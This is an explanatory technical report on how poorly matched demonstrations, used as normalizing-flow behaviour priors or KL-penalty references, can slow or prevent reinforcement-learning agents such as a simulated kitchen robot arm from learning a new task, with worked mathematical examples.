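# Misaligned demonstrations and behaviour priors in reinforcement learning

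## What behaviour priors are and how demonstrations can be misaligned

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An agent usually begins by acting at random. To replace that random start, engineers can fit a model, called a behaviour prior, to the recorded actions of human or machine demonstrators and use it to guide the new agent's learning. This works well when the recordings resemble good behaviour on the new task. When they don't, the prior can slow the agent's learning, hold its performance below what it could have reached without it, or stop it learning at all.

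*APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) trained a robot arm in Franka Kitchen, a simulator with seven household tasks, such as pushing a kettle onto a stove burner and opening a microwave door. As a running example, suppose the arm has recordings that show only how to move the kettle, but it now earns reward for opening the microwave.

### Learning from reward

At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action. In Franka Kitchen the state is 59 numbers covering the objects and the arm's joints, and the action is nine joint velocities. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, often by giving each possible action a probability. After every action the environment returns a new state and a single-number reward. Rietz and colleagues use a reward that subtracts half the distance between the gripper and the target object, subtracts the gap between the door's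 current and desired positions, and adds 100 on success.

The agent aims to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where the discount factor γ is usually just below 1. With γ = 0.995, the setting for the kitchen, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61 per cent as much as an immediate one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the Q-value, Q(s, a), as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Many algorithms learn Q-values by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of the next action. Each estimate therefore depends on other estimates, and estimates are least reliable for actions the agent has rarely tried. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning*, point out that greedily following inaccurate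 early estimates can produce a poor policy.

So the agent has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that don't currently look best, to learn what they lead to. In the simplest scheme, the agent picks a random action a fixed fraction of the time and the best-looking action otherwise.

Rietz and colleagues train all their policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that builds exploration into its objective. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced it, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes its aim as succeeding at the task "while acting as randomly as possible". SAC trains a critic, which estimates Q-values, alongside an actor, which is the policy. The actor maximises the expected sum of r(s, a) + αH(π(·|s)), where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices, and α, the temperature, sets the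 weight of entropy relative to reward. Each update moves the policy towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), so a slightly better action becomes slightly more likely instead of certain. SAC also stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly, even though older versions of the policy produced them.

### Why demonstrations are attractive

Random exploration can be enough when the reward is dense, meaning that it measures progress as well as success. It is often not enough when the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero for almost every state and action. A robot arm rewarded only for opening a microwave must reach the handle, grip it and pull, all by luck, before it gets any reward to learn from.

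In *PARROT* (2020), Singh, Liu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to carry out tasks such as placing a can in a pan, using only small camera images and a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. SAC without any earlier data made no progress on any task, which they attributed to the difficulty of exploring from a random policy. Demonstrations can help with this problem because they show the agent useful behaviour before it has earned any reward.

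The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's action in a given state. Training maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. This doesn't require reward labels, which demonstrations often lack, but it also means that cloning copies bad actions as faithfully as good ones.

Cloning can also fail when the demonstrator is excellent. A small error can take the arm into a state the demonstrator never visited, where the clone has no example to follow and may err further. Murphy contrasts cloning with DAgger, a procedure that runs the learner's own policy, asks an expert for the right action in each state it reaches, and retrains on the answers. DAgger needs an expert available during training, which old recordings can't provide.

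The kind of action distribution a policy uses also matters. When Singh and colleagues cloned their whole dataset into a SAC policy and then trained it on reward, it made progress on only two tasks. They attribute this to the policy's Gaussian distribution, a single bell curve that cannot represent several different good actions for the same state. If half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a bell curve centred on the average points straight at the obstacle. This is one reason to build priors from more flexible models.

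### How old data enters new learning

In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) classify uses of prior knowledge by whether they change where the online learner starts, what it optimises, or what evidence it uses. They write each change with a parameter that, when set to zero, gives ordinary learning from scratch.

The prior can be used as a starting point to set the learner's initial parameters, θ₀ = μθ_prior + (1 − μ)θ_random. With μ = 1, the arm starts out moving the kettle. Nothing in the objective keeps it close to the prior afterwards, so reward for the microwave can gradually overwrite the copied behaviour. This may take a long time in practice because a strong start can still bias later training, as Ma and colleagues note.

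A reference policy changes the learner's objective. The learner maximises J(θ) − λL_ref(θ), where J is the expected return and L_ref is a penalty, commonly based on KL divergence, that grows as the learner's policy departs from the reference. If the reference clones the kettle recordings, the objective penalises the arm for moving differently from those recordings on every attempt, including attempts that open the microwave.

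The recordings can be added to the agent's own experience as extra training data. In Ma and colleagues' notation, the learner maximises a mixture, (1 − β)J_deploy + βJ_prior, where β is the weight on the earlier source. Kettle recordings can be harmless when used this way. They accurately show how the arm and the objects move, and if somebody relabels them with the microwave reward, the critic correctly learns that pushing a kettle does not open the microwave door. Recordings without reward labels are more of a problem. When Singh and colleagues tested other methods for combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning, they gave every unlabelled transition a reward of 0, and they believe the false zeros hurt those methods. They also warn that although SAC can in principle reuse old data, it can have trouble when the policy that collected the data differs a lot from the one being trained.

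The same recordings can serve any of these roles. Ma and colleagues stress that the role depends on the algorithm, since replaying the data makes it extra evidence and penalising departures from it makes it a reference. In their experiments, they switched each form of reliance on and off separately, and found a task where each one helped and another where it hurt. They therefore argue for diagnosing each case instead of searching for one best method.

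A frozen flow prior fits this scheme awkwardly. Singh and colleagues introduced the idea in PARROT, and it runs as follows:

1. They train a normalizing flow on recorded state-action pairs. A flow is an invertible learned function that turns simple random noise into samples resembling the data, with a probability density that one can compute. Theirs takes the current state as a further input.
2. They freeze the flow.
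3. On the new task a latent policy observes the state and outputs a noise vector, the latent action. The flow converts it into a real action, which the robot executes.
4. SAC trains the latent policy on the resulting reward and leaves the flow alone.

At first, the latent policy draws its noise from the same bell curve used to train the flow, so the arm behaves like the demonstrators from its first step. The flow's influence lasts beyond this starting point because training never overwrites it and every later action passes through it. The objective contains no explicit penalty for departing from the demonstrations, and the recordings need never enter the replay buffer. Instead, the flow changes the action space in which the learner searches, as if someone had rewired a joystick so that most positions of the stick move the kettle. Rietz and colleagues say that, to the latent policy, the flow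 is simply part of the environment.

Invertibility is supposed to make the prior safe to use. Every real action has a latent action that produces it, so a latent policy could in theory cancel the prior and open the microwave as well as any other policy. Singh and colleagues rely on this property, though they concede that an action absent from the recordings can become very improbable. Rietz and colleagues report that undoing a misaligned flow is infeasible in practice. Their remedy includes a prior-free actor, a policy that acts directly in the environment, so that the agent can bypass the prior.

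Researchers use "behaviour prior" for several of these mechanisms. Gao and colleagues mainly mean a cloned model that guides policy updates, and they claim that it limits the new policy to the quality of the old data. That claim is too strong as a general rule, because a learner that only starts from poor demonstrations can move away from them. Doing so is harder for a learner that must always act through a model of the demonstrations or is penalised for departing from them.

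### How demonstrations can be wrong

The kettle recordings are a case of goal mismatch, in which the demonstrator acted well but for another goal. Rietz and colleagues trained a separate policy extensively on each kitchen task, treated it as optimal, and recorded 100 episodes from it. The state doesn't include the identity of the task, so a model cloned from the kettle episodes has no input showing that the goal has changed, and it still moves the kettle.

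In a suboptimal demonstration, the demonstrator pursues the right goal but performs the task poorly. In the kitchen, an operator might go for the microwave but fumble the handle and open the door by a roundabout path. Rietz and colleagues tested the equivalent in a racing simulator, where they recorded ten runs by a human driver. The runs had an average return of about 250, far below the roughly 900 that SAC reached on the same track without demonstrations.

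A coverage gap occurs when the recordings lack states or actions that the online task requires. Perfect microwave demonstrations would have one if they all began with the arm on the left and the robot later had to start from the right. *ExpertGen* (2026) deliberately created a gap by training on demonstrations of lifting a banana that lay only in the left half of the workspace. It also raised the friction in a drawer joint from 0.2 to 0.5, so that opening the drawer took a firmer grasp. This change fits best under coverage gaps because the goal stayed the same and the demonstrator may have been faultless under the old physics, but the recordings no longer contained the actions the task required.

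These faults can occur together, and it matters which one causes the failure. Singh and colleagues trained one prior only on grasping objects and another only on picking them up and placing them elsewhere, then tried each on the other kind of task. The pick-and-place prior still worked well for grasping, but with the grasping prior, success on pick-and-place was close to zero. Both pairings change the goal, but placing an object also requires opening the gripper, which the grasping recordings never show. Singh and colleagues suspect this missing action explains the failure. The asymmetry supports them, although they didn't test the explanation by adding gripper-opening back to the data. For the kitchen arm, then, the difference between kettles and microwaves may matter less than whether moving a kettle ever involves anything like pulling a hinged door.

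Goal mismatch is even harder to distinguish from poor execution. Singh and colleagues observe that any trajectory is optimal for some unknown reward, so a clumsy attempt at the microwave task is also an optimal demonstration of some other task. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the demonstrator intended, which a list of states and actions doesn't record.

Authors don't use the vocabulary consistently. Rietz and colleagues define "misaligned" in one place as "in some way sub-optimal" and apply it to both recordings of other tasks and mediocre driving, yet their abstract lists sparse, suboptimal and misaligned demonstrations as separate problems. This report uses "misaligned" for all three faults and the narrower names where the difference matters. In AI alignment, the word instead describes a system whose goals differ from its designers'. Murphy illustrates that problem with Nick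 Bostrom's agent that turns the world into a paper clip factory because it was rewarded for paper clips without the necessary constraints. The microwave reward doesn't have this defect, because it is given for opening the door, which is what the designers want. Only the recordings show something else.

### What the evidence has to settle

A bad prior may change which behaviour scores highest on the quantity the learner maximises, or only which behaviours the learner finds. If the kitchen arm still favoured the kettle to some degree with unlimited time and perfect Q-values, the prior has changed which behaviour scores highest, and more practice won't help. A reference penalty of fixed strength can do this explicitly. If the arm would eventually open the door perfectly but never tries the handle within a realistic amount of training, the problem is in the search, and better exploration might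 fix it. A bad starting point looks like this second case. Invertibility suggests that a frozen flow does too, but SAC's randomness bonus now applies to the latent action, and the flow turns random latent actions into demonstrator-like movement. Whether this changes which behaviour scores highest depends on the mathematics of the flow.

The learner may also be unable to tell that its prior is bad. In a position paper, Ma and colleagues argue but do not prove that an agent can never fully determine where its prior stops being valid. Under sparse reward, the arm receives zero whether the prior keeps steering it to the kettle or the microwave is hard to open, so it cannot distinguish the two problems from the reward alone. Dense reward is more informative because it falls as soon as the arm drifts away from the microwave. Rietz and colleagues replaced the kitchen's original sparse reward with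 a dense one to make exploration easier and training faster. They acknowledge that under sparse reward, with several badly misaligned priors, the Q-values might not reveal which behaviour to avoid.

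## The mathematics of normalizing-flow priors

A flow prior leaves every action available to the agent but can make some extremely hard to find. Both properties follow from how a flow turns noise into actions and how engineers fit it to demonstrations.

### Turning noise into actions

A flow starts from noise with a simple distribution, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. In state s, a function f turns a noise vector z into an action a = f(z; s). The function is invertible, and its inverse recovers the noise from the action, z = f⁻¹(a; s).

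Suppose that a is the velocity of a single joint and that in some state f is a = 1 + 0.1z. About 95 per cent of draws of z fall between −2 and 2, so about 95 per cent of actions fall between 0.8 and 1.2. The flow has squeezed the bell curve to a tenth of its width. Total probability must still be 1, so the curve also becomes ten times as tall. The change-of-variables formula states the same relationship for any smooth invertible function:

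p(a|s) = p_z(f⁻¹(a; s)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(a; s)/∂a|

Here p_z is the density of the noise, and ∂f⁻¹/∂a is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f⁻¹. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f⁻¹ scales a small volume around a. In the example, this factor is 10 everywhere.

### Fitting the flow to demonstrations

Singh and colleagues fit their flow by maximum likelihood, the same objective as in behaviour cloning, with log p(a|s) in place of log π(a|s). Taking the logarithm splits the formula into a noise term, log p_z(z), and a Jacobian term, log|det ∂f⁻¹/∂a|. The noise term is highest when the demonstrated actions correspond to noise near zero, where the bell curve peaks. The Jacobian term is highest when f maps a large volume of noise to a small region around those actions. Training therefore maps most of the likely noise to the demonstrated actions.

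For a one-dimensional flow a = d + e^c·z, the log-likelihood of an action is −½((a − d)/e^c)² − c, plus a constant. Its average over the data is highest when the shift d equals the mean of the demonstrated actions and the scale e^c equals their standard deviation. If the demonstrators moved the joint at a mean velocity of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-fitting prior is a = 1 + 0.1z. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2022) use this form in *CEIP*, with neural networks computing a shift and a scale for each action dimension from the state. They found it more robust to train than a deeper flow.

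A scale of 0.1 is plausible, because Singh and colleagues collected their demonstrations with scripts that added noise drawn from N(0, 0.1) to each action. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, a script with one intended motion in a given state would lead to a flow of this width.

A more consistent demonstrator produces a narrower flow. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, the likelihood keeps rising as the scale shrinks towards zero. Rietz and colleagues added two penalties, each with a weight of 0.001, to stabilise training on data with little variation. One penalises nearby actions that map to very different latent actions, and the other penalises nearby latent actions that map to very different real ones. For a one-dimensional linear flow and a perfectly repetitive demonstrator, these penalties stop the scale from shrinking below roughly 0.045, which still allows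 flows narrower than the one in the example.

### The affine coupling layer

Shifting and scaling a bell curve can only produce another bell curve. Stacking more such layers doesn't help because, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, a chain of linear maps is equivalent to one linear map. To represent demonstrators who pass an obstacle on either side, a flow needs a more flexible function that is still easy to invert and has a Jacobian determinant that is quick to compute.

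Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, met these requirements with the affine coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts. The first part passes through unchanged, and two neural networks read it to decide how to scale and shift the other part. In the version that Singh and colleagues use, the networks also read an encoding ψ(s) of the camera image:

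z′₁ = z₁

z′₂ = z₂ ⊙ exp(v(z₁; ψ(s))) + t(z₁; ψ(s))

Here ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication, v is the scale network and t is the shift network. Suppose that z = (0.5, −1) and that, for z₁ = 0.5 in the current state, the networks give a scale exp(v) of 0.2 and a shift of 0.6. The output is (0.5, 0.4). To invert the layer, we read z₁ = 0.5 from the output, run the networks on it again in the same state to get 0.2 and 0.6, and compute (0.4 − 0.6)/0.2 = −1. This doesn't require inverting the networks, so they can be as complicated as the data require.

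The determinant is also easy to compute. Since z′₁ doesn't depend on z₂, the Jacobian is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. This product is exp(Σv), which is 0.2 in the example.

The dependence on z₁ lets the flow produce several clusters of actions. If t is about +1 when z₁ is positive and about −1 when it is negative, and the scale is small, the second number falls into two groups, one for passing the obstacle on the right and one for passing on the left. Each layer leaves part of its input unchanged, so Dinh and colleagues alternate which part changes. Singh and colleagues stack four layers. Rietz and colleagues stack ten and reverse the order of the dimensions between layers.

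Ghugare and Eysenbach (2025), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control*, replace this fixed reordering with a learned invertible linear map. Their flows matched or beat more elaborate models on many of the 82 tasks they tried, evidence that flows can represent complicated behaviour. However, they trained their flows for each problem, whereas a frozen prior cannot adapt to a new goal.

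### Training the latent policy

Once the flow is fixed, SAC trains the latent policy π(z|s) as usual, with z in place of the action. The replay buffer stores (s, z, r, s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state.

The critic estimates Q(s, z), which is the ordinary Q-value of the action that z produces, Q(s, f(z; s)). Each update moves the estimate towards r + γ[Q(s′, z′) − α log π(z′|s′)], where z′ is sampled from the latent policy. The actor is then updated to increase Q(s, z) − α log π(z|s), using the critic's gradient with respect to z.

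As Rietz and colleagues stress, neither update differentiates through the flow. The critic has to learn from experience what each latent action leads to, including any distortion the flow introduces. It must also learn that the same z produces different movements in states with different shifts and scales.

### The case for invertibility

Singh and colleagues say a good prior should make exploration effective, make the policy easier to learn, and leave the agent in full control of its environment. Their flow helps exploration because random noise passed through it moves the arm towards objects and into contact with them. It makes learning easier because the learner then chooses among mostly sensible movements. The agent keeps full control because the flow is invertible, so the latent policy can produce any action a by outputting z = f⁻¹(a; s).

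The argument extends from single actions to whole policies. Within each state, f pairs every latent action with exactly one real action, so any policy that an actor could produce without the prior has a counterpart in latent actions with the same return. The best achievable return is therefore the same with or without the flow, however bad the demonstrations were.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses each example into a distribution over latent vectors, and a decoder, which turns latent vectors back into examples. Its training does not require the decoder to be invertible or able to produce every action. For instance, the decoder a = 1 + 0.3·tanh(z) could fit the joint velocities in the example fairly well, but it would never produce an action outside the range from 0.7 to 1.3 because tanh always lies between −1 and 1. The latent vector may also have too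 few dimensions. One method that Singh and colleagues tested uses a VAE to generate whole trajectories from eight latent numbers. A trajectory of 25 steps with seven numbers per action contains 175 numbers, so the decoder can produce only a small fraction of the possible trajectories. A flow avoids this restriction because its latent action must have as many dimensions as the real one.

Singh and colleagues also offer experimental support. Two VAE-based methods started with success rates close to PARROT's but levelled off much earlier, and they attribute the difference to invertibility. The more comparable of the two generates one action at a time from the current image, but it differs from a flow in its training objective as well as its invertibility. They also ran only three random seeds per method.

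More importantly, the agent didn't have to overcome its prior in this test. Singh and colleagues assume that the data structurally resemble good behaviour for all or part of the new task, and in their main experiments both the data and the tasks involved picking up and moving objects. The results show that a flow lets an agent refine demonstrated behaviour, but not that the agent can reach behaviour far from the demonstrations, where Singh and colleagues' warning about improbable actions applies.

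### A worked example

Under the flow a = 1 + 0.1z, an undemonstrated action can be extremely improbable. Suppose moving the kettle required a joint velocity near 1, and opening the microwave requires −1. Solving −1 = 1 + 0.1z gives z = −20. The standard normal density is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so its value at z = −20 is e^−200, or about 10^−87, times its value at z = 0. A latent policy that kept drawing from its starting distribution would practically never find this action by chance.

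The latent policy can also move. Its objective allows a mean of −20, and the policy will get there if the critic's slope leads that way. Because da/dz is 0.1, the chain rule makes the slope of value with respect to z a tenth of the slope with respect to the action a. The needed action is also ten times as far away in latent units. With plain gradient ascent and equal step sizes, the real action would therefore move a hundred times more slowly than a prior-free actor's.

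Rietz and colleagues train their actors with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Adam can largely compensate for the shallow slope, but not for the tenfold distance. But it magnifies the errors in the critic's slope along with the slope itself, and these errors are more likely to obscure the slope when it is shallow.

To reach a velocity of −1, the policy also needs Q-values that slope in that direction. At the start, nearly all latent actions lie between −3 and 3, so the critic only has evidence about velocities from 0.7 to 1.3. A dense reward might rise steadily as the velocity falls, in which case the policy can move gradually towards −1. If the reward is sparse and the arm earns nothing until its velocity is close to −1, the Q-values are flat over every velocity tried so far, and the policy has no slope to follow.

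With a scale of 1 instead of 0.1, the flow becomes a = 1 + z and the difficulty mostly disappears:

| | a = 1 + 0.1z | a = 1 + z |
|---|---|---|
| Latent action needed for a = −1 | −20 | −2 |
| Density there, relative to z = 0 | e^−200, about 10^−87 | e^−2, about 0.14 |
| Chance of a starting draw at least that low | about 3 × 10^−89 | 2.3 per cent |
| Slope of value in z, relative to slope in a | 0.1 | 1 |
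| Actions reachable with z between −3 and 3 | 0.7 to 1.3 | −2 to 4 |

Both flows are invertible and centre on the same wrong action. They differ only in how much the demonstrators' actions varied. A skilled, consistent demonstrator with another goal can therefore leave a prior that is harder to escape than the one left by a clumsy demonstrator whose actions varied widely.

The example is simpler than the kitchen arm, which has nine joint velocities, and the exponents add up across all nine. Even with a scale of 1, an action that needs z = −2 in every dimension has e^−18 times the peak density. An arm exploring from scratch with equally wide random actions has much the same trouble, so the prior doesn't cause this part of the difficulty.

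Real flows are also nonlinear, so an undemonstrated action can be hard to reach even when it is not far away in latent space. In one dimension, the change-of-variables formula gives da/dz = p_z(z)/p(a|s), up to sign. Between two clusters of demonstrated actions, p(a|s) is tiny, so da/dz is very large. A modest latent action can produce an action in this gap, but the latent policy has to choose z very precisely, because a slight change moves the action into one of the clusters.

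### Limits on the latent action

The guarantee holds only if latent actions can take any value. Singh and colleagues state no limit on them and start the latent policy from an unbounded normal distribution. Rietz and colleagues list no limit among their settings either.

Yan and colleagues choose a flow partly because, they say, invertibility guarantees control over the whole action space. In their appendix, however, they restrict each dimension of the latent action to the range from −3 to 3, because their reinforcement learning library requires a bounded action space. A sample from a standard normal distribution falls inside this range 99.7 per cent of the time in each dimension, so the limit barely changes what the prior does by itself. But it removes the extreme latent actions, which the agent needs to override the prior.

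With this limit, the flow a = 1 + 0.1z can reach only velocities from 0.7 to 1.3. It has the same restriction as the VAE decoder above, and training cannot remove it. How much the limit matters depends on the fitted scale. In the simplest task that Yan and colleagues use, each action dimension runs from −1 to 1. A flow centred at one end of that range can reach the other end only if its scale is at least two-thirds.

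The scale of the noise also matters when the latent action is limited. Rietz and colleagues fit their flows to noise with a variance of 0.2 instead of 1. With that variance, the flow in the example would have to be roughly a = 1 + 0.22z to produce the same spread of joint velocities. The needed latent action would be about −9 instead of −20, and the flow's slope would be more than twice as steep. The density of that latent action relative to the peak would still be e^−200. Rescaling z can therefore make an action easier to learn, or bring it within a limit, without making it more likely under the prior.

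Rietz and colleagues describe the influence of a misaligned prior as permanent and cite Singh and colleagues as finding that it was infeasible to undo. But Singh and colleagues reported only the grasping prior's failure at placing objects and the risk of low probabilities. The equations support the claim of permanence when the latent action is bounded and the flow is narrow. If the latent action is unbounded, the equations imply that learning may be too slow to succeed in any practical amount of training.

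### States outside the demonstrations

The training likelihood contains only recorded states. In the kettle recordings the microwave door stays shut, so once the arm has pulled it slightly open, the flow receives a door position absent from its training data. Its scale and shift networks still return numbers, but these depend on how the networks happen to extrapolate.

In unfamiliar states, the flow remains invertible because exp(v) is positive for any v, but it loses any connection to what a demonstrator would do. It might centre on an arbitrary velocity with a very small scale, since nothing in the training makes it spread out in such states. This is one reason why a high likelihood doesn't by itself show that a prior applies. The penalties that Rietz and colleagues use don't address the problem, since they smooth the flow with respect to actions and latent actions but not states. Dinh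 and colleagues passed the output of their scale networks through a tanh function with a learned multiplier. This caps how far each layer can stretch or squeeze, but it doesn't move an arbitrary centre back to a sensible action.

Extrapolation can also work well. Singh and colleagues used only objects that were absent from their recordings, and the prior still produced useful movements. They had trained it on 1.25 million state-action pairs involving more than 50 objects, so a new mug or vase was probably similar to something in the training data. In less familiar states, the latent policy can still correct the flow by trial and error, which a plain behaviour clone cannot do. But the policy may have to learn a different correction for every region, because the shift and scale can change quickly from one state to the next.

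### Randomness in latent and real actions

With a flow prior, SAC's entropy bonus applies to z instead of a. The entropies of latent and real actions are related by

H(a|s) = H(z|s) + E[log|det ∂f(z; s)/∂z|]

The extra term measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes space. Ghugare and Eysenbach include the corresponding term when they optimise a flow directly, to account for the randomness of its output. A latent policy trained with ordinary SAC leaves this term out.

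For a = 1 + 0.1z, the extra term is log 0.1, or −2.3, for every latent action, so within that state it doesn't change whether the bonus makes a velocity of 1 preferable to one of −1. The term varies between states, and in a curved flow it also varies between actions. For the same movement with the same real randomness, the latent bonus is larger where the flow squeezes more, which is typically where the demonstrators behaved consistently.

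A frozen flow can therefore change which behaviour scores highest. Rietz and colleagues set the temperature α to 0.1 for the kitchen. Suppose that the flow squeezes all nine joint velocities tenfold along one route and not at all along another. The bonus would then be larger on the squeezed route by 0.1 × 9 × ln 10, or about 2.1 reward units per step. Over 60 steps, the discounted difference would add up to slightly more than the 100 units that the arm receives for success. A tenfold difference in every joint is an extreme assumption, and the effect is proportional to α, which Rietz and colleagues set to 0.005 for the racing car.

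Singh and colleagues instead let SAC adjust the temperature automatically to hold entropy near a target. The choice of target then depends on the flow. In the worked example, a latent policy has a tenth of the real spread of a prior-free actor when both meet the same entropy target.

The entropy bonus can work against the prior. If the Q-values are flat and the temperature is fixed, SAC can only improve its objective by increasing entropy, so it keeps widening the latent distribution unless the software caps its width. With a standard deviation of 20, about 16 per cent of draws would fall at or below −20, and the arm would finally try a velocity of −1. But by then its other movements would be just as extreme, and it would no longer explore like the demonstrator, which was the reason for using the prior.

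The entropy bonus allows this drift because it doesn't pull the policy back towards the original noise distribution, as a penalty on the KL divergence from that distribution would. For a latent policy with standard deviation 1 centred on −20, this divergence is 20²/2, or 200. An invertible flow preserves KL divergence, so the divergence between the agent's real actions and the demonstrators' actions as modelled by the flow is also 200. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 would subtract 20 from the agent's reward each time it used this policy to open the microwave.

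## Theory and tests of penalties that keep a learner near the demonstrations

With a KL penalty, the agent acts directly instead of through a flow, but it pays at every step for acting unlike the demonstrators. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, write the return that the learner maximises as

Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ))]

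Here π₀ is the reference policy and α is the weight of the penalty. The divergence is the average of log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) over the learner's own actions, so it is large when the learner often does things that the reference rarely does. If π₀ gives every action the same probability, the divergence is a constant minus the learner's entropy, and the objective becomes SAC's. If π₀ is cloned from demonstrations, the objective therefore favours the demonstrators' actions, whereas SAC's favours random ones. Developers of language models use the same penalty in fine-tuning.

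### How the penalty moves the optimum

Take a single state in which each action a has a known value Q(a). The learner chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

To find the maximum, define π\*(a) = π₀(a)·exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = α log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + α log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

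α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so the optimum is π\*(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(Q(a)/α).

Suppose the reference gives the wrong action a probability of 99 per cent, and the right action earns a reward 1 higher. The odds of choosing the right action are then (0.01/0.99)·exp(1/α). At α = 0.5 the exponential is about 7.4, so the best policy under this objective chooses the right action about 7 per cent of the time. At α = 0.1 the exponential is about 22,000, and the best policy chooses the right action more than 99 per cent of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the reference.

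| α | Reference gives the right action 10% | Reference gives it 1% | Reference gives it 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% |

A fixed penalty changes which policy is optimal. The learner in this example already has the exact Q-values, so neither more training nor better exploration would change the percentages.

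The penalties add up over many steps. Suppose opening the microwave takes 60 correct choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 per cent under the reference policy, and earns a reward of 100 at the end. The reference policy would succeed with probability 10⁻¹²⁰. Without discounting, and if each action has a predictable result, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by exp(100/α). At α = 0.5 this factor is about 10⁸⁷, so the arm would practically never open the door. At α = 0.1 it is about 10⁴³⁴, so the arm would practically always open it. The more often the task requires the arm to depart from the demonstrator's behaviour, the weaker the penalty must be relative to the total reward.

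If the reference gives an action zero probability, no finite reward can make the learner choose it. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) notes that a policy has a finite value under this objective only if it never takes an action that the reference rules out. The paper also measures its algorithm's regret, the total value lost while learning, against the best policy under the penalised objective. An algorithm could therefore have zero regret and still choose the wrong action 93 per cent of the time.

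Engineers can lower α or fade the penalty out during training. Fading it to zero restores the original optimum, but Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020) point out in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* that someone must then decide how quickly to forget the demonstrations. If the penalty fades too early, the learner loses the help it needed with exploration, and if it fades too late, the learner spends most of its training on the wrong objective.

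### False certainty away from the demonstrations

For continuous actions, the penalty also has a stronger effect when the reference is more certain. Suppose the reference draws a joint velocity from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, while the best velocity is −1 and Q(a) = −½(a + 1)². At α = 0.1, the formula for the optimum gives another normal distribution with mean 0.82, close to the reference's mean. If the reference has a standard deviation of 1 instead, the optimum has mean −0.82, close to the best velocity.

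A Gaussian reference with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ adds α(a − μ₀)/σ₀² to the slope of the loss that the learner minimises, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the pull towards the mean. This would be reasonable if the reference were confident only where there was good evidence, but Rudner and colleagues found that cloned neural networks are often most confident where there is no evidence.

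These clones output a mean and a variance for each state, and engineers fit both by maximum likelihood. As with a flow, nothing in this training makes the network uncertain in states that the demonstrators never visited. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the predicted variance was small along the expert's trajectories but collapsed to nearly zero elsewhere, and it kept falling there as the cloning continued.

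A learner soon strays into states that the demonstrations don't cover. The clone's mean action there is a guess, but its variance is tiny, so the penalty for departing from that guess is very large. Rudner and colleagues prove that for a fixed distance between the learner's action and the clone's mean, the penalty's contribution to the policy gradient grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. This "exploding gradient" can make training unstable as well as pull the learner towards bad actions.

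One experiment tested the effect of variance by itself. It used a mean function that achieved 60 per cent of optimal performance on simulated locomotion tasks, with a constant variance of 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients grew sharply, training became unstable, and returns dropped or collapsed. Variances smaller than these caused arithmetic overflow. The experiment confirms that the variance matters, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effect of unstable training from that of a worse objective, because a smaller variance also moves the optimum closer to the 60 per cent policy.

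If the clone's variance were constant, reducing α by the same factor would cancel the extra pull on the mean. But a real clone's variance differs from state to state, so an α small enough for the states with collapsed variance would leave almost no guidance in the states where the demonstrations are informative.

#### A reference that knows where its data end

As a remedy, Rudner and colleagues propose replacing the cloned network with a Gaussian process, which predicts the action in a new state from the recorded actions in similar states. Its variance in state s is k(s, s) − k(s, S)K⁻¹k(S, s), where k measures the similarity of two states, S is the set of recorded states and K contains their similarities to one another. Far from every recorded state, k(s, S) is close to zero, so almost nothing is subtracted and the variance stays near its full value, k(s, s). The penalty therefore keeps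 the learner close to the demonstrated behaviour near recorded states and weakens farther away.

On the door task, the learner had 25 demonstrations and received a reward only for completing it. With the Gaussian process, it reached a stable success rate of 90 per cent within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, an earlier method that keeps the learner near the data without an explicit reference policy, needed four times as many interactions to do as well, and most other methods learned nothing useful. The Gaussian process also gave higher returns than every competing method on three simulated locomotion tasks, Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

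Another experiment on the door task isolates the effect of the variance better than the one with constant variances. Every learner had a reference with the same mean, which opened the door about 80 per cent of the time on its own. Online training raised success to nearly 100 per cent with the Gaussian process's variance, but with variances from neural networks, success never exceeded about 20 per cent and later declined. Only the variances differed, so the neural networks' wrong variances alone made those learners much worse than the reference itself.

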